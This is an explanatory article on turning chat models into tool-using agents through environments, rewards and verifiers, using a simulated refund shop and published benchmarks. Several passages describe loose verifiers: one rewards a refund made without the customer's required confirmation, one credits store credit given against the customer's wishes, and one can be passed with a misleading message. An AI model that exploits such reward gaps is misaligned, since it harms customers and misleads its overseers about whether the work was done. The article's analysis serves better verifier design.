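# How a chat model is trained into an autonomous agent: environments, rewards, data and meta-learning loops

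## What a chat model needs before it can act on its own

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages, and its job ends with each reply. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps. It calls tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line, reads the results, and continues until it reaches the goal or something stops it. Both can use the same neural network. Most of the difference now comes from further training, in which the model attempts whole tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

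The training scaffold is everything developers build around a chat model to train it to act on its own. It consists of practice environments, rewards, tasks, example solutions, the code that updates the weights, and outer loops that revise the other parts between training rounds.

### Making a chat model

Developers begin with pretraining. The network works through an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token at every position. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the objective as

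$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

which is the log-probability that a network with weights $\Theta$ gives to each token $u_i$, given the $k$ tokens before it, summed over the whole text. Training pushes this sum up. One detail matters for what follows. After each prediction the training program feeds in the true token, whatever the network had guessed, so the network never has to continue from its own mistake. In use, it has only its own output to continue from.

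The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response. Preference tuning follows. People, or a stronger model, compare answers, and developers either adjust the chat model on these comparisons directly or use them to train a reward model that predicts the judgements. In the second method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then tune the chat model to score well under the reward model. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book about training runs on a small budget, that fine-tuning teaches form and preference tuning teaches taste.

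### Why fifty steps are harder than one

Suppose an online shop wants a chat model to handle refund requests by itself. A customer writes that the kettle in her last order arrived cracked and she wants her money back. A simple case may take ten steps, but one with two orders, an expired card and a customer who changes her mind could take fifty.

Knowing the form of a good reply and which replies people prefer does not help the model much here. A warm reply that promises a refund could easily win a comparison between answers even though nobody has looked up the order. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) attributes language models' weak planning in long conversations to the fact that most preference methods treat every task as a single turn, even when the outcome depends on many. This explanation helps justify the multi-turn method the paper proposes, and it leaves out at least two other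 difficulties.

A chat model needs to be very accurate at each step before it can complete long tasks on its own. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and one error makes the task fail, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes fifty steps about 61% of the time; at 95%, about 8%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find the task length at which the success rate falls to $s$, roughly $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$. For a 50% success rate, that length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain that barely shows up on a test of single answers makes the feasible task ten times longer.

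The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Neither assumption holds, and the experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how badly the first one fails. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and almost every model got the first turn right. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the chat history to plant errors in the model's earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Their explanation is that a network trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with more errors. Models that write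 out long reasoning before they answer were largely unaffected.

The second assumption, that no model corrects itself, is closer to the truth for chat models than one might expect. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy from the first case to the second, so a model that falls from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The demonstrations used in fine-tuning are a likely cause. The median example in common fine-tuning sets contains no correction markers, such as "Wait" or "However", while the median in one large set of reasoning traces is 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 traces with corrections cut the blind spot by 76%, and appending the word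 "Wait", without any training, cut it by 89%.

The errors in that comparison were planted, so it does not show that every chat model can recover from its own errors when prompted. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. It may be easy to get a model into the habit of checking, but teaching it to find its own real mistakes looks harder.

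Records of working agents support this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Claude and Kimi, whose training had gone well beyond chat, so these figures suggest that the weakness persists even after a good deal of agent training. Evidence of the error is also usually available before a run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found such evidence in 72% of them, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

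Whether an agent recovers from mistakes also depends on its environment. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, software agents often didn't notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because the environment returned rich feedback. Computer-use agents more often noticed the mistake but stayed stuck.

### The agent loop

An agent is a model inside a loop, and the software that runs the loop is the harness. For the cracked kettle, the harness first assembles a text containing the shop's refund policy, a description of the available tools and the customer's message. This text is the first observation. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a request to find the customer's orders. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's online overview of the field, explains that special tokens mark where a call begins and ends. The closing token halts generation, and the harness parses the call, runs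 it against the shop's database and appends the result to the text. This result is the next observation, an order delivered nine days ago that contains a €40 kettle and a toaster.

The model now asks the customer whether she wants €40 refunded to her original card for the kettle alone. She says yes. The model calls the refund tool, and this time the call changes the database, adding a payment and updating the order's status. The tool returns a confirmation, the model tells the customer, and the harness checks whether to stop. It might stop because the model has declared the task finished, a test has passed, or the model has reached the step limit.

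Van Duijn and colleagues write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. A new harness can immediately make the agent behave differently without changing any weights. The training scaffold does change the weights, and developers can remove it after training. The literature uses these terms inconsistently, and many writers call the harness "the scaffold", as jxzhangjhu does when listing the parts of an environment in the blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*. The harness and the training scaffold also overlap, because every training attempt needs a harness to run it, so a model always learns to act inside a particular harness.

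### The formal decision process

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), and the agent does not see the whole state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP by seven components, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \gamma \rangle$.

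| Symbol | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | All possible states of the environment | The shop's database, together with what the customer wants and has said so far |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | Actions open to the agent | Call a tool, or send the customer a message |
| $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | Probability of the next state, given the current state and action | A refund call alters the database in a fixed way; a message brings a reply that can vary |
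| $\Omega$ | All possible observations | Tool results, error messages, the customer's messages |
| $\mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ | Probability of each observation, given the state and action | A lookup returns one customer's orders, never the whole database |
| $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$ | Reward, a number | 1 at the end if the refund is right and the customer knows the amount, otherwise 0 |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor, from 0 up to but not including 1 | At 0.99, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.61 |

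The agent has to act on its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. (Li and colleagues also include past rewards, which for the refund agent are all zero until the end.) Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after that history, and in a language-model agent the weights determine the policy. The aim of training is a policy with a high expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

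The average runs over everything that can vary between attempts, including the customer's replies.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) treats preference tuning as a one-step version of the same process, in which the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the objective reduces to $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$, the expected score of that response. Wolfe instead counts every token as an action, which gives a chat answer hundreds of steps, but each step only adds a token to a text that the model can already see in full. The refund agent, by contrast, has to take actions to find things out, and some of its actions are hard to undo.

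The shop is a simplified version of the retail domain in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 users, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and a language model playing the customer. Its reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where the first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that issues the right refund without asking the customer to confirm still gets full marks, although it has broken the shop's policy. The reward function defines success in the formal process, but it may leave out some of the shop's requirements.

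Reinforcement learning improves a policy when nobody can write down the right action for every history. It alternates between attempts (rollouts) and weight updates. Suppose the current model tries the kettle case eight times. Sampling makes the attempts differ, and three of them score 1. The update makes the actions in those three trajectories somewhat more probable and the actions in the other five somewhat less probable, and the next round starts from the updated model. The score carries much less information than a demonstration, since it does not identify which of fifty steps led to the success. But the model gets practice in situations that its own actions have created, including bad ones. An attempt that goes wrong at step 12 and recovers scores the same 1 as a clean one, so training can make recovery more likely without anyone having to demonstrate it.

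### From prompted agents to trained ones

Most agents of 2023 and 2024 were existing models placed in a harness. The harness prompted the model to reason, act and reflect in turn, and sometimes added a search procedure, but it left the weights fixed. On *τ-bench*, GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of mid-2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. When it tried each retail task eight times, it solved only about 25% of them every time. (That figure would have been 2% if each try at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, so the model was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.) In 2024 Yao and colleagues took the scores as a sign that agents needed more sophisticated architectures around the model.

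The next advance came from training on problems that gave the model no environment to act in. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are reasoning models associated with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a person, scores the output by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Each problem was still a single turn, but these models often correct themselves in their long reasoning, and that carried over to longer work. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100.

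In 2025 and 2026 developers let models use tools during training. Wolfe describes an early case, ToRL, in which a model learned mathematics with a code interpreter. The share of problems it solved by writing code rose from 40% to 80% over 100 training steps, although most of the experiments allowed only one tool call per problem. Repairing real software needs many calls and a separate machine for each attempt, and one team that Wolfe quotes crashed its container software by launching 512 environments at once. In May 2026 Li and colleagues described a general shift from imitating the trajectories of a stronger teacher model towards reinforcement learning in environments. But Van Duijn and colleagues still place training in tool use under supervised fine-tuning, the older method, and many projects use both methods.

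### What data passes through

The data in the training scaffold consists of tasks and demonstrations. A task is an instruction plus a starting state, here the customer's request and a database that contains her order. Demonstrations are successful trajectories, and developers often fine-tune the model on some of them before any reinforcement learning. Without this warm start, all eight attempts at the kettle case might score 0, leaving the update with no success to reinforce.

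Each attempt then gets a fresh copy of the environment. Otherwise, the first attempt's refund of the kettle would still be in place when the second began. The harness runs the current model in this copy and records the trajectory. The verifier, which is a program or another model, then computes a reward from the trajectory and the final state. jxzhangjhu considers the verifier the most important part of an environment. This is reasonable because the update code receives only the reward. If a shop's verifier ignores the customer's confirmation, training gives the agent no incentive to ask for it.

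The update code uses the trajectories and their rewards to produce new weights, which the harness uses in the next round of attempts. There may also be an outer loop that changes the next round based on the results of the last one, such as the share of attempts that succeeded on each task. It might add harder refund cases, make the verifier stricter, repair a tool, or switch to a different harness.

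## Building the environment for a domain task

Builders train the refund agent in a copy of the shop. During training the agent may refund the same kettle thousands of times, and in the real shop each refund would cost €40 and stay on the books. The copy has a database, tools that read and change it, a written policy, a simulated customer, and a way to reset everything after each attempt.

### The refund shop, part by part

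The database starts as a schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the constraints between them. The shop needs tables for customers, orders, items, cards and refunds, and one constraint is that every refund must point to an existing item. Seed rows then fill the tables. The kettle case needs only one customer, one order and two items, but with just those rows the agent could hardly refund the wrong order. A careful builder therefore adds a second customer with the same surname, an older order that also contains a kettle, and an expired card. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate the rows. The model is given the tasks first, and it writes the data each one needs, plus some variation. The resulting databases average 18.5 tables and 129 rows.

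The builder also has to freeze the date inside the copy of the shop. The kettle arrived nine days ago, and if the copy used the real date, the order would pass the 30-day refund limit during a month of training.

The agent accesses the tables only through typed tools. Each argument has a declared type, so a call with the word "forty" as the amount returns an error.

| Tool | Kind | Arguments | What it does |
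|---|---|---|---|
| `find_orders` | Read | Email address | Returns the customer's order numbers |
| `get_order` | Read | Order number | Returns items, prices, delivery date and card |
| `issue_refund` | Write | Order number, item, amount, card | Adds a refund and updates the order |
| `issue_credit` | Write | Customer, amount | Adds store credit |

The division into read and write tools is common in this work. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats every tool call as either reading from a database or writing to it. *EnvScaler* (2026) writes each environment as a program class with the tools as its methods, and has a language model sort the operations into reads and writes before it writes any code.

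The builder next writes the policy, which the agent reads at the start. It allows refunds to the original card within 30 days of delivery, after the customer has confirmed the amount, and offers store credit if the card has expired. The builder must decide which of these rules to enforce in code. If `issue_refund` rejects orders delivered more than 30 days ago, the agent cannot break that rule and has little reason to learn it. But the tool has no access to the conversation, so it cannot enforce the confirmation rule. That rule can appear only in the policy, and the agent can still break it.

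The customer is a second language model with private instructions. It might be told to play someone whose kettle arrived cracked, who wants a refund to their card, and who doesn't know the order number. The simulated customer is the least reliable part of the shop. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, two annotators checked each of a sample of conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. In the retail domain, the customer made a mistake in 40% of conversations, and in 12% the mistake made the task impossible to complete. If the 12% rate held for the kettle case, about one attempt in eight would fail whatever the agent did.

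Barres and colleagues did better in a new telecom domain, where the customer has a broken phone connection. They gave the simulated customer a mock phone with its own database and tools, so when the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer looks it up instead of making something up. The customer made mistakes in 8 of 50 conversations (16%), compared with 20 of 50 in retail. Task-breaking mistakes fell from 6 conversations to 3 (6%), but those counts are too small to rely on. The drop in all mistakes is harder to attribute to chance. The refund customer could have something similar, such as a photo of the crack and a list of cards that it can read from.

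Resetting the shop is easy if the database is a single file, because the harness can copy the file before each attempt. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 separate copies at once for every weight update. The customer starts each attempt with an empty conversation, but its replies will still vary between attempts.

Before any training, the builder should check that the task is unsolved at the start and that the tools can solve it. Barres and colleagues define each telecom problem by three sets of functions. Initialisation functions create the problem (turn airplane mode on), solution functions fix it (toggle airplane mode), and assertion functions test the final state (the phone has service). Let $s_0$ be the state after initialisation, $s_k$ the state after the first $k$ of $n$ solution calls, and $A(s)$ equal 1 if all assertions hold in state $s$. A valid task then satisfies

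$$A(s_k) = 0 \;\text{ for } k = 0,\dots,n-1, \qquad A(s_n) = 1$$

For the kettle, the assertion is that exactly one refund exists, for €40, for the right item and to the right card. The check would catch a seed database that already contains the refund, or a refund tool that crashes. It also makes it easy to generate many tasks. Barres and colleagues grouped their small problems into 15 sets, took at most one from each, and got 2,285 verified combinations. They describe these tasks as provably correct, which is true of the tool calls. But the check doesn't involve the simulated customer or the policy. A reference solution that refunds an order after 40 days would pass even if the policy forbids refunds that late, and a simulated customer who refuses to confirm the amount can still block a task that passed the check.

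### From one shop to thousands

A language model drafted the telecom domain's database, tools and tests, and people corrected the code until all the tests passed. Barres and colleagues concede that new domains still depend heavily on human experts. That is acceptable for a benchmark with three domains. But developers who want an agent to handle unfamiliar software train it on hundreds or thousands of environments, so they need a mostly automated way to build them.

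*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) creates tasks by breaking working software. The team took 128 popular Python projects from GitHub. For each project, an agent installed the code and ran the existing tests, and a person confirmed the installation steps. The team saved the result as a machine image that can be started afresh for every attempt. They then generated candidate bugs in five ways and kept only those that made at least one previously passing test fail. A language model wrote the bug report given to the agent attempting the fix.

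| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Median lines edited | Issues solved after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several bugs combined | 96.9% | 11 | – |
| A model asked to add a bug | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| A random edit by a program | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model asked to rewrite a function from its description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| A past change to the project, undone | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

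About half of all candidates survived, which left 50,137 tasks. Building the set cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one author's time. Because tasks from the same project share a machine image, the set takes up 295 gigabytes instead of the estimated 50 to 150 terabytes that one image per task would have needed. The last column of the table comes from a smaller experiment, in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful trajectories from each source and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people had selected for clarity. With margins of 1.5 to 1.8 points, the bottom three sources are indistinguishable. Asking a model directly for a bug had the highest yield of the four but produced the lowest-scoring agent, so a builder who tunes the procedure for yield alone may end up with a large set of poor tasks.

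Published results conflict on whether artificial bugs train models as well as real ones. Yang and colleagues reached 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified with 500 trajectories from SWE-smith. A model trained on 491 trajectories from SWE-Gym, a smaller set of real issues, scored 20.6%, but with a different harness. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained models on both sets with the same procedure and found SWE-smith slightly worse despite its larger size. This second comparison is better controlled, but the researchers were also introducing their own dataset of real issues, so they had an interest in the result.

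Creating a task by breaking a working system guarantees that a solution exists, since undoing the edit makes the tests pass again. But the method requires a working system with good tests, which a refund desk may not have. It can still be used for customer service, as in the telecom tasks, where the builder starts with a working phone and switches something off.

Fang and colleagues start from tool documentation instead. They collected descriptions of over 30,000 programming interfaces (APIs) and turned each one's parameter list into a vector. They linked two tools if their lists were similar enough. For example, `get_order` and `issue_refund` would be linked because both take an order number. A clustering algorithm then split this network into more than 1,000 groups, and a language model checked the pairs within each group and corrected the links. They treated each group as a domain, derived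 a database schema from its tools' parameters, and implemented each tool as Python code that reads or writes that database.

To make a task, the program fills the database, picks a tool at random and follows the links from one tool to the next until it reaches a maximum length or a dead end. It generates arguments and executes each call, which produces a correct sequence of calls and a correct final database. A simulated user then receives a request that would require those calls. This method guarantees that the tools can produce the result, but not that anyone would want it. For example, following matching parameters could produce a task that looks up an order, refunds it and then changes its delivery address. The team used the environments to collect trajectories for fine-tuning. They kept an attempt only if its final database matched the correct one or, for tasks that involved no writes,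 if its calls matched exactly. They deliberately kept successful attempts in which a tool had returned an error.

Fang and colleagues still invent the contents of the database. *Agent-World* (2026) instead uses an agent to mine this data from the web, and then a coding agent to write the tools and their tests.

Coding exercises are a more abstract starting point. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes a problem such as finding the number closest to K in a sorted list, and hides the list. The agent gets one tool that returns the list's length and K, another that returns the number at a given position, and a third that submits an answer. It must solve with a series of calls what a programmer would solve with a loop. To check that the tools suffice, the team has a language model write ten programs that use them. The environment passes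 if at least one program gives the right answer on every test input. A solvable task can still fail this check, so the procedure probably discards some good environments. Passing is strong evidence that a task is solvable, weakened slightly because the model writing the programs sees example outputs that the agent does not. Further filters require at least four different tools and between 10 and 256 calls, and remove tasks that are easy for an existing model. This leaves about 13,000 environments and 80,000 tasks, which take 44 calls on average. The tasks involve no customer or policy. Models that reason at length sometimes worked out the answer in their reasoning instead of using the tools, so the team made the inputs harder for those models.

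Wang and colleagues start with the least material, only the names of 100 popular web domains. From these a language model invents 1,000 scenarios, such as "an online shopping platform". One filter keeps scenarios in which users create and change records, and another removes near-duplicates. For each scenario, the model then follows the steps of software development, writing ten tasks, the database schema they require, seed rows, a specification of the tools, the tools' code, and code that checks the result. The specification has to come before the code because an environment can exceed 3,000 lines, too many for the model to write without a plan.

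After each step, the program runs what the model has written. If it crashes, the error message and the faulty code go back to the model, up to five times. The database, seed-data and code steps each succeeded in 87% to 88% of cases and needed about 1.1 tries on average, so most crashes were easy to fix. Generating 100 environments with GPT-5 cost $57, and the tool specification was the most expensive part. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) later trained agents for general tool use on these environments.

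Repair from error messages establishes only that the code runs, and a task may still have no solution. The repair loop doesn't produce a known solution, whereas Yang et al., Fang et al. and Du et al. all have one for each task, whether it is the original code, an executed sequence of calls or a program that passed.

All of these methods also add environments one at a time. *ToolSpace* (2026) points out that this determines which tools can appear together before anyone samples a task. A refund task that involves the shop's database, a courier's tracking page and a bank would need one environment containing all three.

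### Replacing the code with a model

A language model can also replace the program behind the tools. When the agent calls `get_order`, the model reads the call and writes what the shop would have returned. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such a system, DreamGym, in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. They took recorded trajectories from existing benchmarks, had a language model explain why each action led to the next state, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to produce the explanation and then the state. While the agent trains, the fine-tuned model receives the task, the conversation so far and the most similar steps from a store of past experience. It returns the next state and, at the end of the task, a reward of 1 or 0. It represents a web page as a clean list of elements, without the underlying HTML. It also generates variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds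 and sometimes fails.

Because the imitator will continue any task for as long as the agent does, yield is not meaningful for this method, so Chen and colleagues compare agents trained in the imitation with agents trained in the original benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained entirely in the imitation reached 63.9% on the shopping site WebShop, compared with 65.0% after 80,000 steps in the original. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, the figures were 66.3% and 70.9%. After another 5,000 steps in the original WebShop, the agent trained in the imitation reached 75.0%.

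The imitation had its clearest advantage on WebArena, a set of realistic websites that are slow to run and hard to reset. Agents trained in DreamGym solved 9.1% to 14.5% of tasks, depending on the model and the algorithm, while agents trained on the sites themselves solved 4.8% to 7.3%. Chen and colleagues mention success rates above 30% in one place, but their results table supports that number only as a relative improvement. Training in the imitation also took a third to a fifth of the effort. They count the imitation as using no real data, which is true of the agent's practice, but the imitator learned from thousands of recorded real steps. A shop that has never let an agent use its order system would have no such records.

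When a model simulates the shop, its responses can also contradict earlier steps. If the agent refunds the kettle at step 8 and looks up the order at step 20, a database returns the stored refund, but the simulating model has to recover it from the text of earlier steps. When Chen and colleagues removed those steps from the model's input, GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the states it generated much less consistent. Removing the written explanations led to more invented facts, and the success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%.

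Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training three sizes of Qwen3 on the same tasks and tools, once with the generated code behind the tools and once with GPT-5 imitating it. They tested the results on three benchmarks, and the models trained with code scored higher in all nine comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 on BFCLv3, a test of function calling, before training, 65.9 after training with code and 52.5 after training with the imitation. The gap was smaller on τ²-bench, where it scored 26.4% before training, 33.5% with code and 31.3% with the imitation. The largest model fell from 36.7% to 31.4% on τ²-bench after training with the imitation.

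This is good evidence against asking a general-purpose model to improvise a world it has never seen. It is weaker evidence against DreamGym, whose imitator was trained on recordings from the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues tested the agent. More clearly, an imitated world takes far more compute to run than a coded one. With 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns, it can need some 20,000 calls to a large model for every weight update, and Wang and colleagues made up to 96 updates. A database handles the same requests with almost no compute. Code is the obvious choice for the refund shop, whose rules fit in a few hundred lines. An imitator makes more sense for a website that nobody can copy or reset, preferably as an inexpensive first stage before practice on the site itself.

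### What realism adds

In the shop so far, only the agent can change anything, and the customer just talks. A real customer might also have to photograph the crack, or she might cancel the order in the app while the agent is still looking it up. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, both the agent and the customer can act. The agent controls the customer's account, but only the customer has the tools to operate the phone. Formally, the process becomes a decentralised POMDP with two players, each with its own actions and observations, and a state that combines the agent's database, the user's database and the conversation history.

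To measure what this adds, Barres and colleagues also removed the user and gave the agent all the tools. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of tasks with the user, 18 points fewer than without, and o4-mini lost 25 points. So a good part of the difficulty lay in getting the user to do the right thing, even when the agent could have done it alone. The strongest models soon overcame this difficulty. A few months later, Fang and colleagues listed GPT-5 at 96.7% on the telecom tasks, above its 81.1% in retail. But a shop that trains its agent only with customers who talk and take no actions themselves gives it no practice in guiding a user's actions.

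In most environments, the simulated clock also stops while the model generates text, so an agent can reason for five minutes without any consequence. *ARE* (2025) introduced a platform in which simulated time runs independently of the agent, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used it for 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score of the models tested, but it solved 0% of the timed tasks. It solved 34.4% when the time it took to generate text was not counted. Those models date from 2025, and the scores will have changed since, but an agent trained in an environment where the clock stops still has no reason to learn when a quick answer is better than a perfect one.

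Requests can also be ambiguous. The customer may write "refund my order" when she means only the kettle, or she may have two kettles on two orders. Froger and colleagues include contradictory or unclear tasks, where the agent should ask before it acts. GPT-5 solved 51.9% of these, and most other models solved less than 20%. An agent needs someone to ask in order to practise this, but the environments of Wang and colleagues include no conversation, and no tasks that the agent should refuse. After training in them, the 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests for hallucinated tool use, while the other two sizes barely changed. Wang and colleagues suspect the drop came from their reward for correctly formatted calls, which always encouraged using a tool.

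The most demanding standard of realism is a faithful copy of the software a business runs, and generated shops fall far short of it. The shops Wang and colleagues generated leave out logins and anything that requires clicking, and their realism is limited by what the language model knows about real shops. Fang and colleagues compared some of their generated databases and tools with the official ones in τ-bench and found them highly consistent, but τ-bench is itself a simplified shop. A real payment service can accept a refund and then time out, and an agent that doesn't know whether the money has moved may try again and refund the customer twice. Builders can add such behaviour on purpose. Froger and colleagues made tools fail at random, changed the arguments they accept and sent the user spam. They also kept the data consistent between apps, so that a person in the address book has the same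 details in the email and chat apps. In the refund shop, the courier's delivery date should likewise match the one in the order table, unless the task is about a mismatch.

Chen and colleagues doubt that all this effort is necessary. They think an agent can learn from varied, informative and causally sound experience even if the environment is far from realistic. Their WebShop results support this view for visual realism, since the agent did nearly as well without ever seeing a real page. But in their benchmarks time doesn't pass and nobody but the agent acts, so the results provide little evidence about whether a builder can leave out passing time or other people. For the refund shop, it would be reasonable to give the consequences of actions the highest priority and the look of the screens the lowest.

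### How a faulty copy spoils training

Generated environments contain many bugs. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of theirs, and one model found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. The researchers also analyzed the bugs by hand and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code did not handle and 14% to operations that violate the database's constraints. Most bugs affect a few tools in rare cases, but the two models flagged 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks as impossible to complete because of a bug. Human builders make such mistakes too, and WebArena, τ²-bench and SWE-bench all needed corrections after release.

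Suppose the refund tool crashes whenever an order contains more than one item. If all eight attempts at the kettle case fail, the computing time is wasted. It is worse if a wrong action can still pass. An agent that correctly tries to refund the kettle gets an error and scores 0, while one that issues store credit against the customer's wishes might satisfy a loose verifier and score 1. Training then makes the wrong action more likely. A bug can also hide the agent's mistakes during training. If the copy silently ignores a second refund for the same item, the agent can pick up a habit of repeating calls, which costs money in the real shop.

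Wang and colleagues' verifier can label an attempt as an environment error, which happened in about 4% of attempts during training. This label helps builders find bugs, but the reward formula gives it 0, the same as a mistake by the agent. Discarding those attempts would be safer.

It is hard to say how much harm bugs do in practice. The same two inspectors judged 57% and 47% of the tasks in EnvScaler's environments to be blocked, about four times as many as in the cleaner environments. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in EnvScaler's environments fell from 53.8 to 36.8 on BFCLv3, as one might expect, but it reached 39.4% on τ²-bench, above the 33.5% of the model trained in the cleaner ones. EnvScaler also used supervised fine-tuning and started from existing tasks, which Wang and colleagues suspect overlap with τ²-bench, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bugs. A proper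 test would train one copy of a model in environments with bugs and another copy in the same environments after the bugs were fixed.

Blocked tasks are also easy to mistake for hard ones. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, 24% to 28% of tasks were never solved. Some of these must be among the 11% to 14% that nobody could solve, although they interpret the unsolved share as a sign that the tasks are challenging. For the refund shop, running one known solution through the tools before training would distinguish blocked tasks from hard ones.

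## Turning an attempt into a reward

Running a known solution through the tools shows that an agent could solve the kettle task. The builder still needs a verifier that turns each of the agent's attempts into a number. One attempt may refund the kettle after two needless lookups, another may refund the toaster, and a third may only apologise.

### From database checks to overall verdicts

Verifiers differ mainly in how much judgement they need. A program that compares two databases needs none, while a model that grades a whole conversation has to judge everything at once.

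| Verifier | What it reads | What it returns | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State comparison | The final database, sometimes also the agent's messages | 1 or 0 | Fails acceptable outcomes the builder did not foresee; passes a right result reached badly |
| Tests | The behaviour of the finished code | Pass or fail for each test | Misses bugs that no test covers; a bad test fails correct code |
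| Tests plus a learned judge | Test results and the record of the attempt | A count of passed tests plus a probability | The judge may believe the agent's own account |
| Rubric | The answer or the record, one criterion at a time | Usually a weighted score from 0 to 1 | Credits criteria that are only partly met; ignores whatever the rubric omits |
| Overall verdict | The answer or the record, without criteria | One grade, such as 1 to 10 | Passes failures that sound like successes |

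For a state comparison, the builder runs the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and keeps the result as the target. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench then compares hashes (short fingerprints computed from the contents) of the tables the agent can change, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains. The agent may look things up in any order and any number of times. But *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which also compares final databases, counts every missing, extra or incorrect change as a failure. This wrongly fails some attempts when the shop would accept more than one outcome. If `issue_refund` also stored a free-text reason, an agent that wrote "cracked" would fail against a target containing "arrived damaged".

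The comparison can also be too lenient. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the comparison ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction, among other things, and that most τ-bench tasks leave the optional checks on actions and communication out of the main reward. When a task requires the agent to tell the customer something, Yao and colleagues search its messages for an exact string such as "54.04". If the string were "40", an agent could pass by writing that it cannot refund €40 and fail by writing "forty euros".

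Tests serve the same purpose for code as the comparison does for databases, and their reliability depends on how well they are written. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter coding agent make 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems. At least one of the 26 succeeded on 64.4%, which is the score a perfect verifier would have reached by picking one attempt per problem. The team trained a second model to write new tests. They then discarded patches that did worse than others on the project's existing tests and picked the patch that passed the most new ones. This method solved 43.7% of the problems.

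The new tests often could not distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed on the buggy code or failed on the correct fix. On a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

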